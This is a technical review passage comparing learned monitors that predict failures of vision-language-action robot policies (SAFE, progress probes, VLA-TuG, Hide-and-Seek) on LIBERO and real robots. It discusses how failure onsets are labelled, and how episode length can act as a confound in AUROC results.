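Gu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 in simulation on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, with 50 episodes per task. In each run, they kept three random tasks out of training, trained the probes on 60% of the episodes from the other seven (210 episodes) and used the remaining 40% to measure performance on familiar tasks. They also tested a reproduction of π0 on two robots in SimplerEnv, with four tasks per robot and 100 episodes per task, and kept one task per robot out of training. They repeated both experiments with three random splits of the tasks.

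The real-robot test used π0-FAST on a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures from each of 13 tasks. Three tasks were left out of training, and the test used five splits.

Failed LIBERO episodes run to the time limit, so their readings would add up to a larger sum than those of successful episodes even if every reading were the same. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC.

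The table gives the AUROC on tasks left out of training. The last column shows results for the baseline with the best average. This baseline stores the activations from training and checks whether each new one is closer, by cosine distance, to those from successes or those from failures.

| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Nearest stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
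| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.703 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.713 |
| Average of these four | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.739 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.595 |

Most of SAFE's average lead comes from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO tests, the three methods are nearly tied, with averages of 0.757, 0.760 and 0.748. The SimplerEnv result depends on a single unseen task per robot in each split, and SAFE-MLP's AUROC there had a standard deviation of 0.08 between splits. The test of π0 on LIBERO has only about 22 failures in its 150 episodes from unseen tasks, because the policy succeeded in 85% of its episodes. On familiar tasks, all three methods averaged between 0.81 and 0.82, so if training a probe has an advantage over storing activations, it is in transfer to new tasks.

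On the real robot, SAFE-MLP scored 0.868 on familiar tasks but only 0.642 on new ones, and no other monitor did better. A score of 0.642 means that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. This explanation seems plausible, but it is not encouraging for a method meant to work on new tasks.

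### Does adding up or remembering help?

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) reran both SAFE designs with 21 splits in each of six settings. They added another policy, UniVLA, and reused Gu and colleagues' real-robot recordings. They also trained SAFE-MLP's network with cross-entropy and without the sum, so each call has its own score and the episode's score is the highest of these.

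Averaged over the six settings, the AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.714 with the sum and 0.718 without it, but the gap was much larger in some individual settings. Leaving out the sum gave a far higher AUROC for π0-FAST on LIBERO (0.855 compared with 0.684) and a lower one for OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm (0.714 compared with 0.832). The two versions also used different losses, so we can't tell whether the sum or the loss caused these differences.

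Four groups have compared SAFE-MLP with SAFE-LSTM on tasks left out of training.

| Test on unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP (sum) | SAFE-LSTM (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, average of four simulated tests | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| *SAFE*, real robot | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, average of six settings | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Zhu and colleagues, after 60 actions | 0.806 | 0.741 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, simulation | 0.896 | 0.859 |

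The learned memory does worse in every row, though the first three rows share some recordings, so they are not fully independent, and the two designs also differ in their loss. The LSTM did win in some individual settings, such as π0-FAST on LIBERO, but there is little sign overall that a more flexible way of combining calls helps. A few hundred training episodes may be too few to learn which parts of the past matter. Training the LSTM to fit each score to the next one, instead of to the final outcome, raised its average from 0.691 to 0.728 in Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' tests.

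Zhu and colleagues' row is useful because every episode was still running after 60 actions, so episode length could not reveal the outcome. Their own monitor reached an AUROC of 0.850 at that point. It also had information about the robot's movements and the type of disturbance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging activations. Removing the averaged activations lowered the monitor's AUROC to 0.791.

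A score can rank episodes fairly well and still be a poor probability. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On OpenVLA's unseen LIBERO tasks, the standard SAFE-LSTM got 0.255, slightly worse than that constant answer, even though its AUROC was 0.69. An operator shouldn't read a score of 0.8 from it as an 80% chance of failure. The researchers did not compute a Brier score for the summed version of SAFE-MLP, because its score can rise to t and so is not a probability.

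### Progress probes compare the robot with a schedule

Both SAFE designs learn from recorded failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect on a real robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probes need only successful demonstrations, because they estimate what fraction of the task remains.

The estimates are fairly accurate when the robot succeeds. On successful episodes of π0.5, they explained 83% of the variance in the remaining share (R² = 0.83). Other policies seem to encode progress too. In *KeyMemVLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a different policy and found an average error of 0.115, compared with about 0.25 for always guessing "halfway". The error fell to 0.088 when they also trained the policy to name its current subtask.

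Having 60% of the task left is normal early in an episode but a sign of trouble near the end. So the failure score is the reading minus the share of the task that an average successful run would have left at that point. After t calls, that share is 1 − t/μ, where μ is the average number of calls in a successful run. The monitor ignores negative scores, which mean the robot is ahead of schedule.

Suppose μ is 50 and the robot works normally for 20 calls before its gripper gets stuck on the edge of the stove. The images stop changing, so the reading stays the same.

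| Call | Reading (share remaining) | Expected share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm would come about 15 calls after the robot got stuck, because the score rises only as time passes. A dropped pot could trigger the alarm sooner. If the drop made the scene look like the start of the task again and the reading jumped to 0.9 at call 20, the score would reach 0.3 immediately. But if the robot carried on with an empty gripper and the probe's reading depended mainly on the arm's position, the score might never rise.

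The probe has no memory, so the elapsed time is the only information about the past in its score. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the highest score in an episode as the score for the whole episode. Doubling the call rate would have little effect, because t and μ would both double.

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated tests, the progress probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 for whole episodes but 0.788 for individual moments. The table compares this probe with the two SAFE designs.

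| Monitor | Episodes, all tasks | Moments, all tasks | Episodes, unseen tasks | Moments, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 |

SAFE-MLP beats the progress probe on three of the four measures and trails by only 0.004 on the fourth. However, SAFE was trained on 300 successes and 300 failures, and the progress probe nearly matches it on whole episodes with half the data and no failures. The progress probe also does almost as well on new tasks as on those it was trained on.

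The progress probe is clearly weaker at judging individual moments. The stuck gripper example suggests why. Bhardwaj and colleagues label every moment after a failure as failed, but the stuck gripper's score at call 21 would be only 0.02. A slow robot that succeeds after 75 calls would have a score of 0.3 at call 45, even if every reading were correct. The monitor would then rank the moment from the successful episode above the one from the failed episode. When each episode is reduced to its maximum score, the failed episode's score has time to catch up.

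### An inconsistency in the real-robot results

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm, with six tasks and 20 episodes per task, half of which failed. They report state-level AUROC for each task, along with an average. For monitors trained on all six tasks, the reported averages do not match the means of the task values.

| Monitor | Average as printed | Mean of the six task values | Average on unseen tasks |
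|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.70 | not tested |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FAIL-Detect, on activations | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The progress probe ranks first by the printed averages, but averaging the task values directly puts it second to FAIL-Detect, which also trains only on successes. On unseen tasks, the printed averages match the means of the task values, apart from rounding, and the progress probe has a clear lead.

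Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because STAC has the same six task values in both hardware tables but a printed average of 0.45 in one and 0.46 in the other. The uncertainty part of FIPER also has identical task values in both tables, but averages of 0.57 and 0.59. Bhardwaj and colleagues may have pooled the moments from all six tasks and computed a single AUROC, which need not equal the mean of six separate ones. That could account for every row, although the caption calls the column an average across tasks.

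There may also be a misprint in the progress probe's value for pouring coffee beans, which is 0.26, far below chance. If the true value were 0.62, with the digits swapped, the probe's mean would be exactly 0.78, though this would explain only one row. The 0.26 is also suspicious because the probe reached 0.84 on the coffee-bean task when that task was left out of training, and it is hard to see why training on a task would make the result so much worse. The 0.84 also conflicts with the paper's explanation that spilled beans barely change the activations.

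The progress probe ranks second only because of this one value. Without the coffee-bean task, its mean over the other five is 0.81, compared with 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. On unseen tasks, it leads even without coffee beans, averaging 0.80, compared with 0.68 for FAIL-Detect and 0.66 for SAFE-MLP. But each task has only ten failures and ten successes, so a few unusual episodes could shift a task's AUROC considerably.

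## Which moments of a failed episode should count as failure in training?

Researchers usually know how an episode ended, but a probe gives a reading at every policy call. To train it on failures, they have to decide what the right reading would have been at each call of an attempt that went wrong. (Progress probes avoid this decision because they learn from successes alone.)

Suppose a failed episode has 50 calls. The gripper loses its hold on a pot at call 30, the *failure onset*, then moves aimlessly until time runs out. At call 5, the robot is approaching the pot as it does in successful attempts. By call 45, the mistake has been obvious for a while. Neither call is clearly a good example of what the probe should detect.

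Published work labels such an episode in at least six ways. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues) counts every call as failure. Podolinsky and colleagues compared that scheme with three others, called pre-onset, onset and post-onset. The last two use a window of 2.4 seconds, or six calls for GR00T in simulation. Mahato and Ren count the last K steps before the failure as failure and leave a gap before those steps. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) counts calls from the onset onwards. The table applies all six schemes to the example, with K reduced to 5 so that the gap fits.

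| Scheme | Calls labelled "not failure" | Calls left out | Calls labelled "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | none | none | 1–50 |
| Pre-onset | none | 31–50 | 1–30 |
| Onset window | 1–23 | 31–50 | 24–30 |
| Post-onset | 1–23 | none | 24–50 |
| Window with a gap | 1–14 | 15–24, 31–50 | 25–30 |
| From the onset | 1–29 | none | 30–50 |

In successful episodes, every call counts as "not failure" under all six schemes.

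Call 10 counts as a failure in two rows but not in the other four, because the schemes train the probe to estimate different things. With pre-onset labels and a cross-entropy loss, the best score at call 10 is the share of similar-looking episodes that go on to fail, so the score is a forecast. With labels that start at the onset, the best score is 0, because the robot has not failed yet. Ma and colleagues describe failure labels on early calls as noise. That is fair if the probe is meant to recognise a failure in progress, but training it to forecast failure requires those labels.

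### VLA-TuG and the calls after the onset

Podolinsky and colleagues' probe, VLA-TuG, passes the activations from each call to an LSTM with 256 memory units. Three small networks take this memory as input. The first outputs the failure score, and the second estimates which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or a wrong object. The third learns to match a text embedding of what the robot is doing, and serves only as an extra training signal. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of the three losses. The second and third networks made no consistent difference to failure detection.

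The data set has 3,180 simulated episodes, of which 1,537 failed. GR00T and π0.5 rarely fail on ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks, so Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the main camera's view in half of those episodes. Most of the failures come from 218 tasks in LIBERO-X, where they held out single tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as pushing buttons. They also recorded 399 attempts on a real robot arm, of which 254 failed.

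VLA-TuG uses pre-onset labels and leaves calls after the onset of failure out of the loss. Labeling those calls as successes would give the probe contradictory examples, because their activations already reflect a failed attempt. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that labeling them as failures would teach the probe what a failed attempt looks like instead of what precedes one.

To test this, they trained the same probe with four of the schemes. They measured the share of failures that trigger an alarm at or before the onset, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that picked episodes at random and raised the alarm on the first call would score 20. Each cell gives the result on familiar tasks, then on new ones. The LIBERO-X figures are averages over the three ways of holding out tasks.

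| Labels | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 75.1 / 47.9 | 70.5 / 47.4 | 67.6 / 42.1 |
| Whole episode | 77.6 / 52.0 | 64.5 / 43.8 | 49.9 / 30.4 |
| Onset window | 73.3 / 45.4 | 60.3 / 39.5 | 47.6 / 34.0 |
| Post-onset | 73.5 / 50.2 | 37.4 / 41.8 | 27.7 / 24.4 |

The four schemes differ in whether the early calls count as failure and whether the calls after the onset stay in the training data. On familiar LIBERO-X tasks, leaving out the calls after the onset adds 18 points if the early calls count as failure and 20 if they do not. Counting the early calls as failure adds 20 to 22 points. Both gains are smaller on new tasks, where leaving out the calls after the onset adds 10 to 12 points and counting the early calls as failure adds 6 to 8.

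The early failure labels help partly because the measure gives full credit for an alarm at any time up to the onset, even on the first call. A probe that has learned to stay below the threshold until the last 2.4 seconds is therefore at a disadvantage. The benefit of leaving out the later calls is harder to attribute to the measure.

For π0.5, whole-episode labels do slightly better than pre-onset labels, but results on new tasks vary so much between splits (a standard deviation of 21 points for pre-onset labels) that the difference means little. The size of the effect on LIBERO-X probably has to do with episode length. Failed attempts there last 60 seconds, and the onset times of the different kinds of failure average about 12 seconds. Roughly four-fifths of the calls in a failed episode therefore come after the onset, compared with about three-fifths in LIBERO-10. Over a third of the LIBERO-X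 failures involve the wrong object, and these begin at 5.8 seconds on average. With whole-episode labels, nine in ten "failure" examples from such an attempt come after the robot has already gone wrong.

Labels alone may not make this much difference. SAFE-LSTM also trains on whole-episode labels, and it used the same activations in the same study. It averaged 63.9 on familiar LIBERO-X tasks and 37.2 on new ones, compared with 49.9 and 30.4 for VLA-TuG trained on those labels. However, Podolinsky and colleagues tried 12 settings for SAFE-LSTM and gave it a threshold that varies over time, while VLA-TuG had a single configuration and a constant threshold. Even when VLA-TuG was not trained on whole-episode labels, it scored only about four or five points higher than SAFE-LSTM.

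### A gap between failure and normal operation

A window label creates a sharp boundary between calls that look almost the same. In the example, the onset-window scheme labels call 23 "not failure" and call 24 "failure", although little may have changed in the 0.4 seconds between them. To avoid this, Mahato and Ren leave a band of steps out of training. For an OpenVLA episode that fails at step 240, with K = 20, steps 220 to 240 count as failure, steps 1 to 179 do not, and the 40 steps in between are left out.

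They then evaluated the probe with K = 15, so steps 220 to 224 count as failure in training but as "not failure" in the test. This mismatch was an oversight, and they could fix it by refitting the probe on the stored activations. It probably lowers the AUROC slightly, because the test penalizes high scores that the probe was trained to give. Their test label is also 0 for every step after the failure, so a score that correctly stays high after a drop counts as a mistake.

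Mahato and Ren also built a monitor using only episode outcomes as labels. They averaged the activations over each episode, subtracted the mean for successful episodes from the mean for failed ones, and scored each step by how far its activations lie along that direction. This method is close to whole-episode labelling. On failed episodes with a black rectangle over part of the image, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.654 at layer 16, compared with 0.972 for the probe trained with window labels.

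Most of that gap disappeared when they applied both monitors, without retraining, to episodes with shifted camera images, where the AUROCs were 0.635 and 0.689. When they also included steps from successful episodes, the AUROCs were about equal, at 0.731 and 0.725. The monitors differ in how they were fitted as well as in their labels, but much of the window label's apparent advantage seems to have been specific to the training conditions.

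### Finding the informative moments from outcomes alone

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) don't use labels for individual calls. They assume only that a failed episode contains at least one moment that looks worse than anything in a successful episode. This kind of problem is called *multiple-instance learning*, where each label applies to a group of examples and training has to find the ones responsible for it.

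Their detector is an LSTM that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training pairs failed episodes with successful ones and compares only the highest score in each:

peak loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the failed episode + highest score in the successful episode)

Suppose the scores in a failed episode are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, and the highest score in a successful one is 0.4. The loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6, and training raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.4. If the detector gave a high score to an ordinary approach to the pot, the highest scores in successful episodes would rise too, and the loss would not fall. So the highest scores in failed episodes should move to moments that occur only in failures.

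A second loss shapes the rest of the episode. It treats the largest jump between neighbouring scores as the onset, in this case the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 at the third score. The average should be higher from that point on than before it:

onset loss = max(0, 0.5 − average from the jump onwards + average before it)

The averages are 0.6 and 0.15, a gap of 0.45. This is 0.05 short of the 0.5 margin used for π0, so the loss is 0.05. (The margin for OpenVLA is 0.2.) The total loss is the peak loss plus a small multiple of the onset loss. Park and colleagues use the peak loss alone for the first 50 passes through the data, because the largest jump is meaningless until the scores have some structure. The detector was not much better than chance when trained with only the onset loss.

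The table gives *balanced accuracy* on tasks left out of training. This is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Chance is 0.5. VLABench is another simulated benchmark.

| Test on new tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.686 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.609 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.484 |
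| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | 0.914 | 0.797 | 0.714 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.595 |

Hide-and-Seek has the highest score in every row, though the real-arm tests use only 40 episodes of a single new task per run. On VLABench, a method that compares new activations with stored ones scored 0.704, almost the same as Hide-and-Seek. Hide-and-Seek's lead over SAFE-MLP is smaller on familiar tasks in all three simulated tests. On the real arm, SAFE-MLP scored higher than Hide-and-Seek on the familiar cube tasks (0.992 vs. 0.966) but much lower on the familiar kitchen tasks (0.784 vs. 0.968).

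Park and colleagues also trained their detector with the episode's label on every step. Balanced accuracy, averaged over familiar and new tasks, fell by 19.4 points for OpenVLA and 18.6 for π0. But SAFE-MLP also uses whole-episode labels, and it trails their full method by only about 4 and 5 points, respectively, on the same average. As with VLA-TuG, whole-episode labels caused a large drop in the group's own design, but the gap between the full method and a SAFE probe built around such labels was much smaller. The smaller gap probably better indicates what someone would gain by switching from *SAFE*, although it also includes the effect of every other difference between the methods.

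Memory did help here. Replacing the LSTM with a network that sees one window of activations at a time lowered balanced accuracy from 0.843 to 0.765 for OpenVLA and from 0.888 to 0.743 for π0. The value of memory is less clear for the two SAFE designs. SAFE-LSTM trails SAFE-MLP in every row of the table above, but it did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons that Podolinsky and colleagues made of early detection, including all six on familiar tasks.

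The peak loss does not favour moments before the failure over moments after it. To see where the scores peak, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the onset of failure in videos. With OpenVLA, the marked onset came 40.1% of the way through the episode on average, the largest jump in score at 41.7% and the peak at 50.8%. With π0, these came at 47.8%, 47.0% and 54.6%. The jump is close to the marked onset on average, but individual episodes could still be far off in both directions. Park and colleagues tested this more directly by training with the GPT-5.2 onsets in place of the jumps. On new tasks, this version reached 0.836 instead of 0.834 for OpenVLA and 0.924 instead of 0.892 for π0, but it did worse on familiar π0 tasks. Exact onset labels would therefore add little to this method.

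### Labels from the robot's own actions

Ma and colleagues start with labels that they can compute automatically from the planned actions, then add a few better labels that take more effort to get. At each call to the policy, they measure how far the new action chunk departs from the unexecuted part of the previous one, the average size of the planned movements, and the size of the movements the robot will execute. They add a running average of each signal, combine everything in a weighted sum and rescale it to between 0 and 1. They then train a probe on the policy's activations to predict this number.

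In the second stage, they select the episodes where the probe is least certain, and people label each call in those episodes. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the probe's output, averaged over the episode. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the output is 0.5, and falls to 0.20 when the output is 0.05.

The free labels can miss robots that freeze. Ma and colleagues say that very small movements suggest a stuck robot and very large ones suggest erratic motion. But a weighted sum can only rise or fall with the size of the movements, so it can't flag both extremes. If large movements raise the label, a motionless gripper with a consistent plan gets a label close to 0, the same as smooth normal operation. Human annotation in the second stage could correct this, but a probe that outputs 0.05 for a frozen robot has low entropy, so those episodes may never reach an annotator. Being stuck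 or making no progress was the most common kind of failure in Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-10 data, at 25% for π0.5 and 30% for GR00T.

Ma and colleagues report that their method beats existing monitors with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, for whole episodes and for individual moments. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper because its code was not public, and obtained weaker results. On new LIBERO-X tasks, the rebuilt version averaged 22 on their early-detection measure, only slightly above the 20 of a random alarm. This measure disadvantages a probe trained to recognise failure from the onset onwards, because later alarms earn no credit. The rebuilt version may also differ from the original.

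### When does a failure begin?

Five of the six schemes in the first table require an onset, the moment when the failure begins. The onset is fairly clear when a robot drops a pot, but Gu and colleagues, who marked onsets by hand in their videos, found it ambiguous when a robot froze or kept missing its grasp.

Papers also differ on when failure begins. For Ma and colleagues, it begins when the robot first clearly deviates from the task, for example by missing the object. Podolinsky and colleagues use the earliest point at which the decisive mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, the point at which an operator would take over. Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find the first irreversible mistake, or the first frame where the robot clearly can't recover and isn't correcting itself. If a gripper misses a mug at calls 22, 26 and 30 and then stops trying, failure could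 begin at call 22 under Ma and colleagues' definition and at call 30 or later under Park and colleagues'. Podolinsky and colleagues' definition allows either.

Their labels came from Gemini, at about one cent per failed episode, and they report no check against human labels. If a robot behaved sensibly but too slowly, the onset is the end of the episode, so pre-onset labelling counts the whole attempt as failure. Park and colleagues did check GPT-5.2's onsets. Four researchers watched 76 failed episodes and agreed with the model's mark in 90.7% of 304 ratings. This is reassuring about large errors, but the raters could see the mark as they watched and were told to accept small offsets. The study could have measured the error in seconds if they had marked the onsets independently.

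Mahato and Ren marked failures with simulator rules that nobody had checked by hand. For instance, an object counts as dropped if it falls by more than 0.06 units and ends up more than 0.12 units from the gripper. A robot counts as stalled if it gets less than 0.015 units closer to its target over 25 steps. This rule applies only at the end of those 25 steps, so the whole 15-step "pre-failure" window lies inside the stall. In such episodes, a high score in the window may mean that the probe is detecting a failure already under way instead of predicting one.

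The effect of an onset error depends on the scheme. Suppose an annotator marks the onset in the 50-call example at call 33 instead of 30.

| Scheme | "Failure" calls, onset at 30 | "Failure" calls, onset at 33 | Calls that switch from "failure" to "not failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 1–50 | 1–50 | none |
| Pre-onset | 1–30 | 1–33 | none |
| Onset window | 24–30 | 27–33 | 24–26 |
| Post-onset | 24–50 | 27–50 | 24–26 |
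| Window with a gap | 25–30 | 28–33 | none |
| From the onset | 30–50 | 33–50 | 30–32 |

The error does little harm to pre-onset labels. Three of the 33 failure examples now show the aftermath, but no call gets the opposite label. The onset window is affected most, because three of its seven failure examples come from after the drop and the three calls it should have started with are now labelled normal. The gap protects against such reversals, but three of the six failure examples still come from the aftermath. If the annotator marks call 27 instead, pre-onset labelling leaves out the three calls closest to the failure, while the onset-window and post-onset schemes label three normal calls as failures.

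Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset one or two seconds later and recomputed the results. On new LIBERO-X tasks, a two-second shift raised VLA-TuG's early-detection figure by 2.1 to 2.4 points and SAFE-LSTM's by 3.5 to 4.0, without changing VLA-TuG's rank. On the real robot, where VLA-TuG had led by less than a point, a one-second shift put SAFE-LSTM ahead of it. They did not retrain the probes, so the test measures how onset errors affect the evaluation but not how they affect the training labels.

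The effect of a timing error on training depends on its size relative to the window. If an annotator is one second late, a 2.4-second window still mostly covers the right period. Mahato and Ren's 20-step training window lasts only one second of simulated time, so the same error would move almost all of it past the failure.

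## Is the probe detecting failure or only telling the time?

On some benchmarks, a monitor can reach a perfect AUROC without any information about the robot. In LIBERO, only failed attempts run to the time limit. Suppose ten attempts succeed at control timestep 250 and ten others fail at the limit of 500. If the failure score is the elapsed time, its highest value is 250 in every success and 500 in every failure. Every failed episode therefore scores higher than every successful one, so the AUROC is 1. It would still be 1 if the successes ended anywhere between 100 and 499.

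A trained probe can turn into a clock of this kind. SAFE-MLP adds up its readings, so if its network outputs the same value c for every activation, the score after t calls is

s_t = c + c + … + c = c · t

With c = 0.1 and a policy that runs at every timestep, the successes end with a score of 25 and the failures with 50.

SAFE-MLP's loss even favours a clock. With a constant output c, the loss is c · T(T + 1)/2 for a successful episode of T calls and (1 − c) · T(T + 1)/2 for a failed one. For one success of 250 calls and one failure of 500, that adds up to

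31,375 · c + 125,250 · (1 − c)

which keeps falling until c reaches 1. So if the activations contained no information about the outcome, training on complete episodes would push the score towards s_t = t.

### Cutting episodes to the same length

Gu and colleagues mention in the appendix to *SAFE* that a score of s_t = t would detect every LIBERO failure perfectly, so they cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one. If the shortest success in the example took 240 timesteps, every episode would be cut to 240. The score would then be the same for all of them, and because ties count as half, its AUROC would be 0.5.

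The cut also makes the test harder for a monitor that does detect failure. If the robot drops the pot at timestep 300, the episode counts as a failure even though nothing has gone wrong by the cut at timestep 240. And a single unusually quick success shortens every other episode of the task.

Elapsed time can still affect the AUROC if researchers pool episodes from several tasks, because each task has its own cutoff. Suppose a short task has 50 episodes cut at timestep 150, of which 10 failed, and a long task has 50 cut at timestep 300, of which 35 failed. A clock that scores episodes only by elapsed time gives every episode of the long task a higher score, and its AUROC over all 100 episodes is 0.75. Computing the AUROC within each task and then averaging gives 0.5. It is unclear from the description of the correction whether Gu and colleagues pooled the episodes or averaged the AUROCs of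 the separate tasks.

The SimplerEnv and real-robot tests don't need the cut, because all episodes of a task have the same fixed length. But these episodes continue after the robot succeeds, so a probe can score well just by detecting that the task is complete. Suppose a probe outputs 1 at each timestep while the task is unfinished and 0 afterwards. In a task of 400 timesteps, an episode that succeeds at timestep 250 has a total of 250, and every failed episode has a total of 400. The AUROC of these totals is 1, although the probe gives no warning of any failure.

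Gu and colleagues show two successful real-robot episodes in which SAFE-MLP's score stops rising once the task is complete. This is sensible for a monitor, but part of SAFE-MLP's AUROC on fixed-length episodes may come from recognising success that has already happened. The LIBERO results largely avoid this problem because almost no attempts have finished by the cutoff.

SAFE-MLP clearly tracks more than elapsed time, since it stayed well above chance on new LIBERO tasks after the cut, and also in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of episodes that were all still running.

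### The clock in the progress score

The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues has the failure score reading − (1 − t/μ), which is the same as

score = reading + t/μ − 1

The term t/μ, elapsed time divided by the average length of a successful run, measures only time. If μ were 250 and the probe always read 0.5, a run that succeeded at timestep 250 would have a highest score of 0.5 and a run that failed at timestep 500 would have a highest score of 1.5, so the AUROC would again be 1.

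Bhardwaj and colleagues count an attempt as failed if it doesn't succeed within the time limit. They don't mention matching episode lengths, and they report no clock baseline. Adding one would take a few minutes and would mean replacing the reading with a constant and recomputing the AUROC on the same 600 episodes.

Another experiment in the paper limits how much of the failure detection could come from tracking time. It applied the same recipe to activations from four models and measured how well each probe estimated progress on successful episodes (R²) and how well it detected failures.

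| Model that supplies the activations | R² for progress | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Robometer, as released | 0.63 | 0.61 |

(The paper's main comparison gives 0.909 instead of 0.93 for what seems to be the same π0.5 probe.)

All four scores contain the same t/μ, so that term can't account for the differences between them. Failures probably lasted much less than twice as long as successes in these episodes, because the lowest AUROC is only 0.61. If they had lasted twice as long, t/μ − 1 would have reached 1 in every failure, and even a useless probe would have separated the episodes almost perfectly, provided its readings stayed between 0 and 1. A smaller difference in length could still have raised all four AUROCs somewhat, and we can't tell by how much without the baseline.

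Cutting episodes to equal length does not remove the effect of elapsed time on state-level AUROC, which compares individual moments. Suppose one attempt succeeds at timestep 250, while another goes wrong at timestep 200 and runs to 500. Bhardwaj and colleagues would label every moment after timestep 200 in the second attempt as failed. These moments come late, so elapsed time alone separates them from the others with an AUROC of 0.99. If we cut both episodes at timestep 250, the AUROC is still 0.94. This makes the state-level AUROCs of 0.788 for the progress probe and 0.894 for SAFE-MLP hard to interpret.

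### Comparing moments with the same elapsed time

A stricter test compares only moments from the same task and the same timestep. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, ran one on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that share one scene, using 1,400 successful and failed episodes with a limit of 300 timesteps. Most successes took fewer than 150 timesteps, so a predictor that used only elapsed time would have done very well on whole episodes.

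They trained linear probes to predict a value for each moment. In a failed episode, the value is always 0. In a successful episode of T timesteps, the value at timestep t is

v_t = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

which is 1 at the last timestep and 0.37 a hundred timesteps earlier.

The matched test paired moments from the same task and timestep whose values differed by at least 0.2. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher value. A predictor that used only the task and timestep would tie on every pair and get 50%. The main π0.5 probe ordered 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly. Ten versions of the probe, from two parts of the network with five random seeds each, averaged 92.2%, and the worst got 89.6%.

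This rules out elapsed time as the explanation for the probe's ordering. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also randomly swapped which moment of each pair counted as the higher one, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This shuffled-label control adds little, because random swaps would bring any probe to 50% on average, whatever it relied on.

The published 92% accuracy also doesn't separate two kinds of pair. Some pairs consist of a success and a failure, while others can consist of two successes that take different amounts of time. At timestep 60, an attempt that will succeed after 80 timesteps has a value of 0.83, and one that will succeed after 130 has a value of 0.50. A probe can rank these correctly by recognising which robot is closer to finishing, without detecting any failure. All the pairs come from three tasks, and the description of the test doesn't specify whether the probe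 was trained on the same episodes.

Zhang and colleagues also compared π0.5 with other sources of features. The table gives the R² for predicting the value from each model's best layer. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

| Features | Held-out episodes, known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| π0.5 | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2, an image encoder | 0.690 | 0.510 |
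| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| The robot's own state, such as its joints | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Fraction of the episode, t/T | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Task label | −0.001 | −0.002 |

Most of the signal is available from a general-purpose image encoder unrelated to the policy. This agrees with the PaliGemma result above, which also came from a model without robot training. π0.5's own best result came from its vision encoder rather than its later layers. The paper reports the matched test only for π0.5 and not for DINOv2, so we can't tell whether the policy's activations add anything once elapsed time is controlled for.

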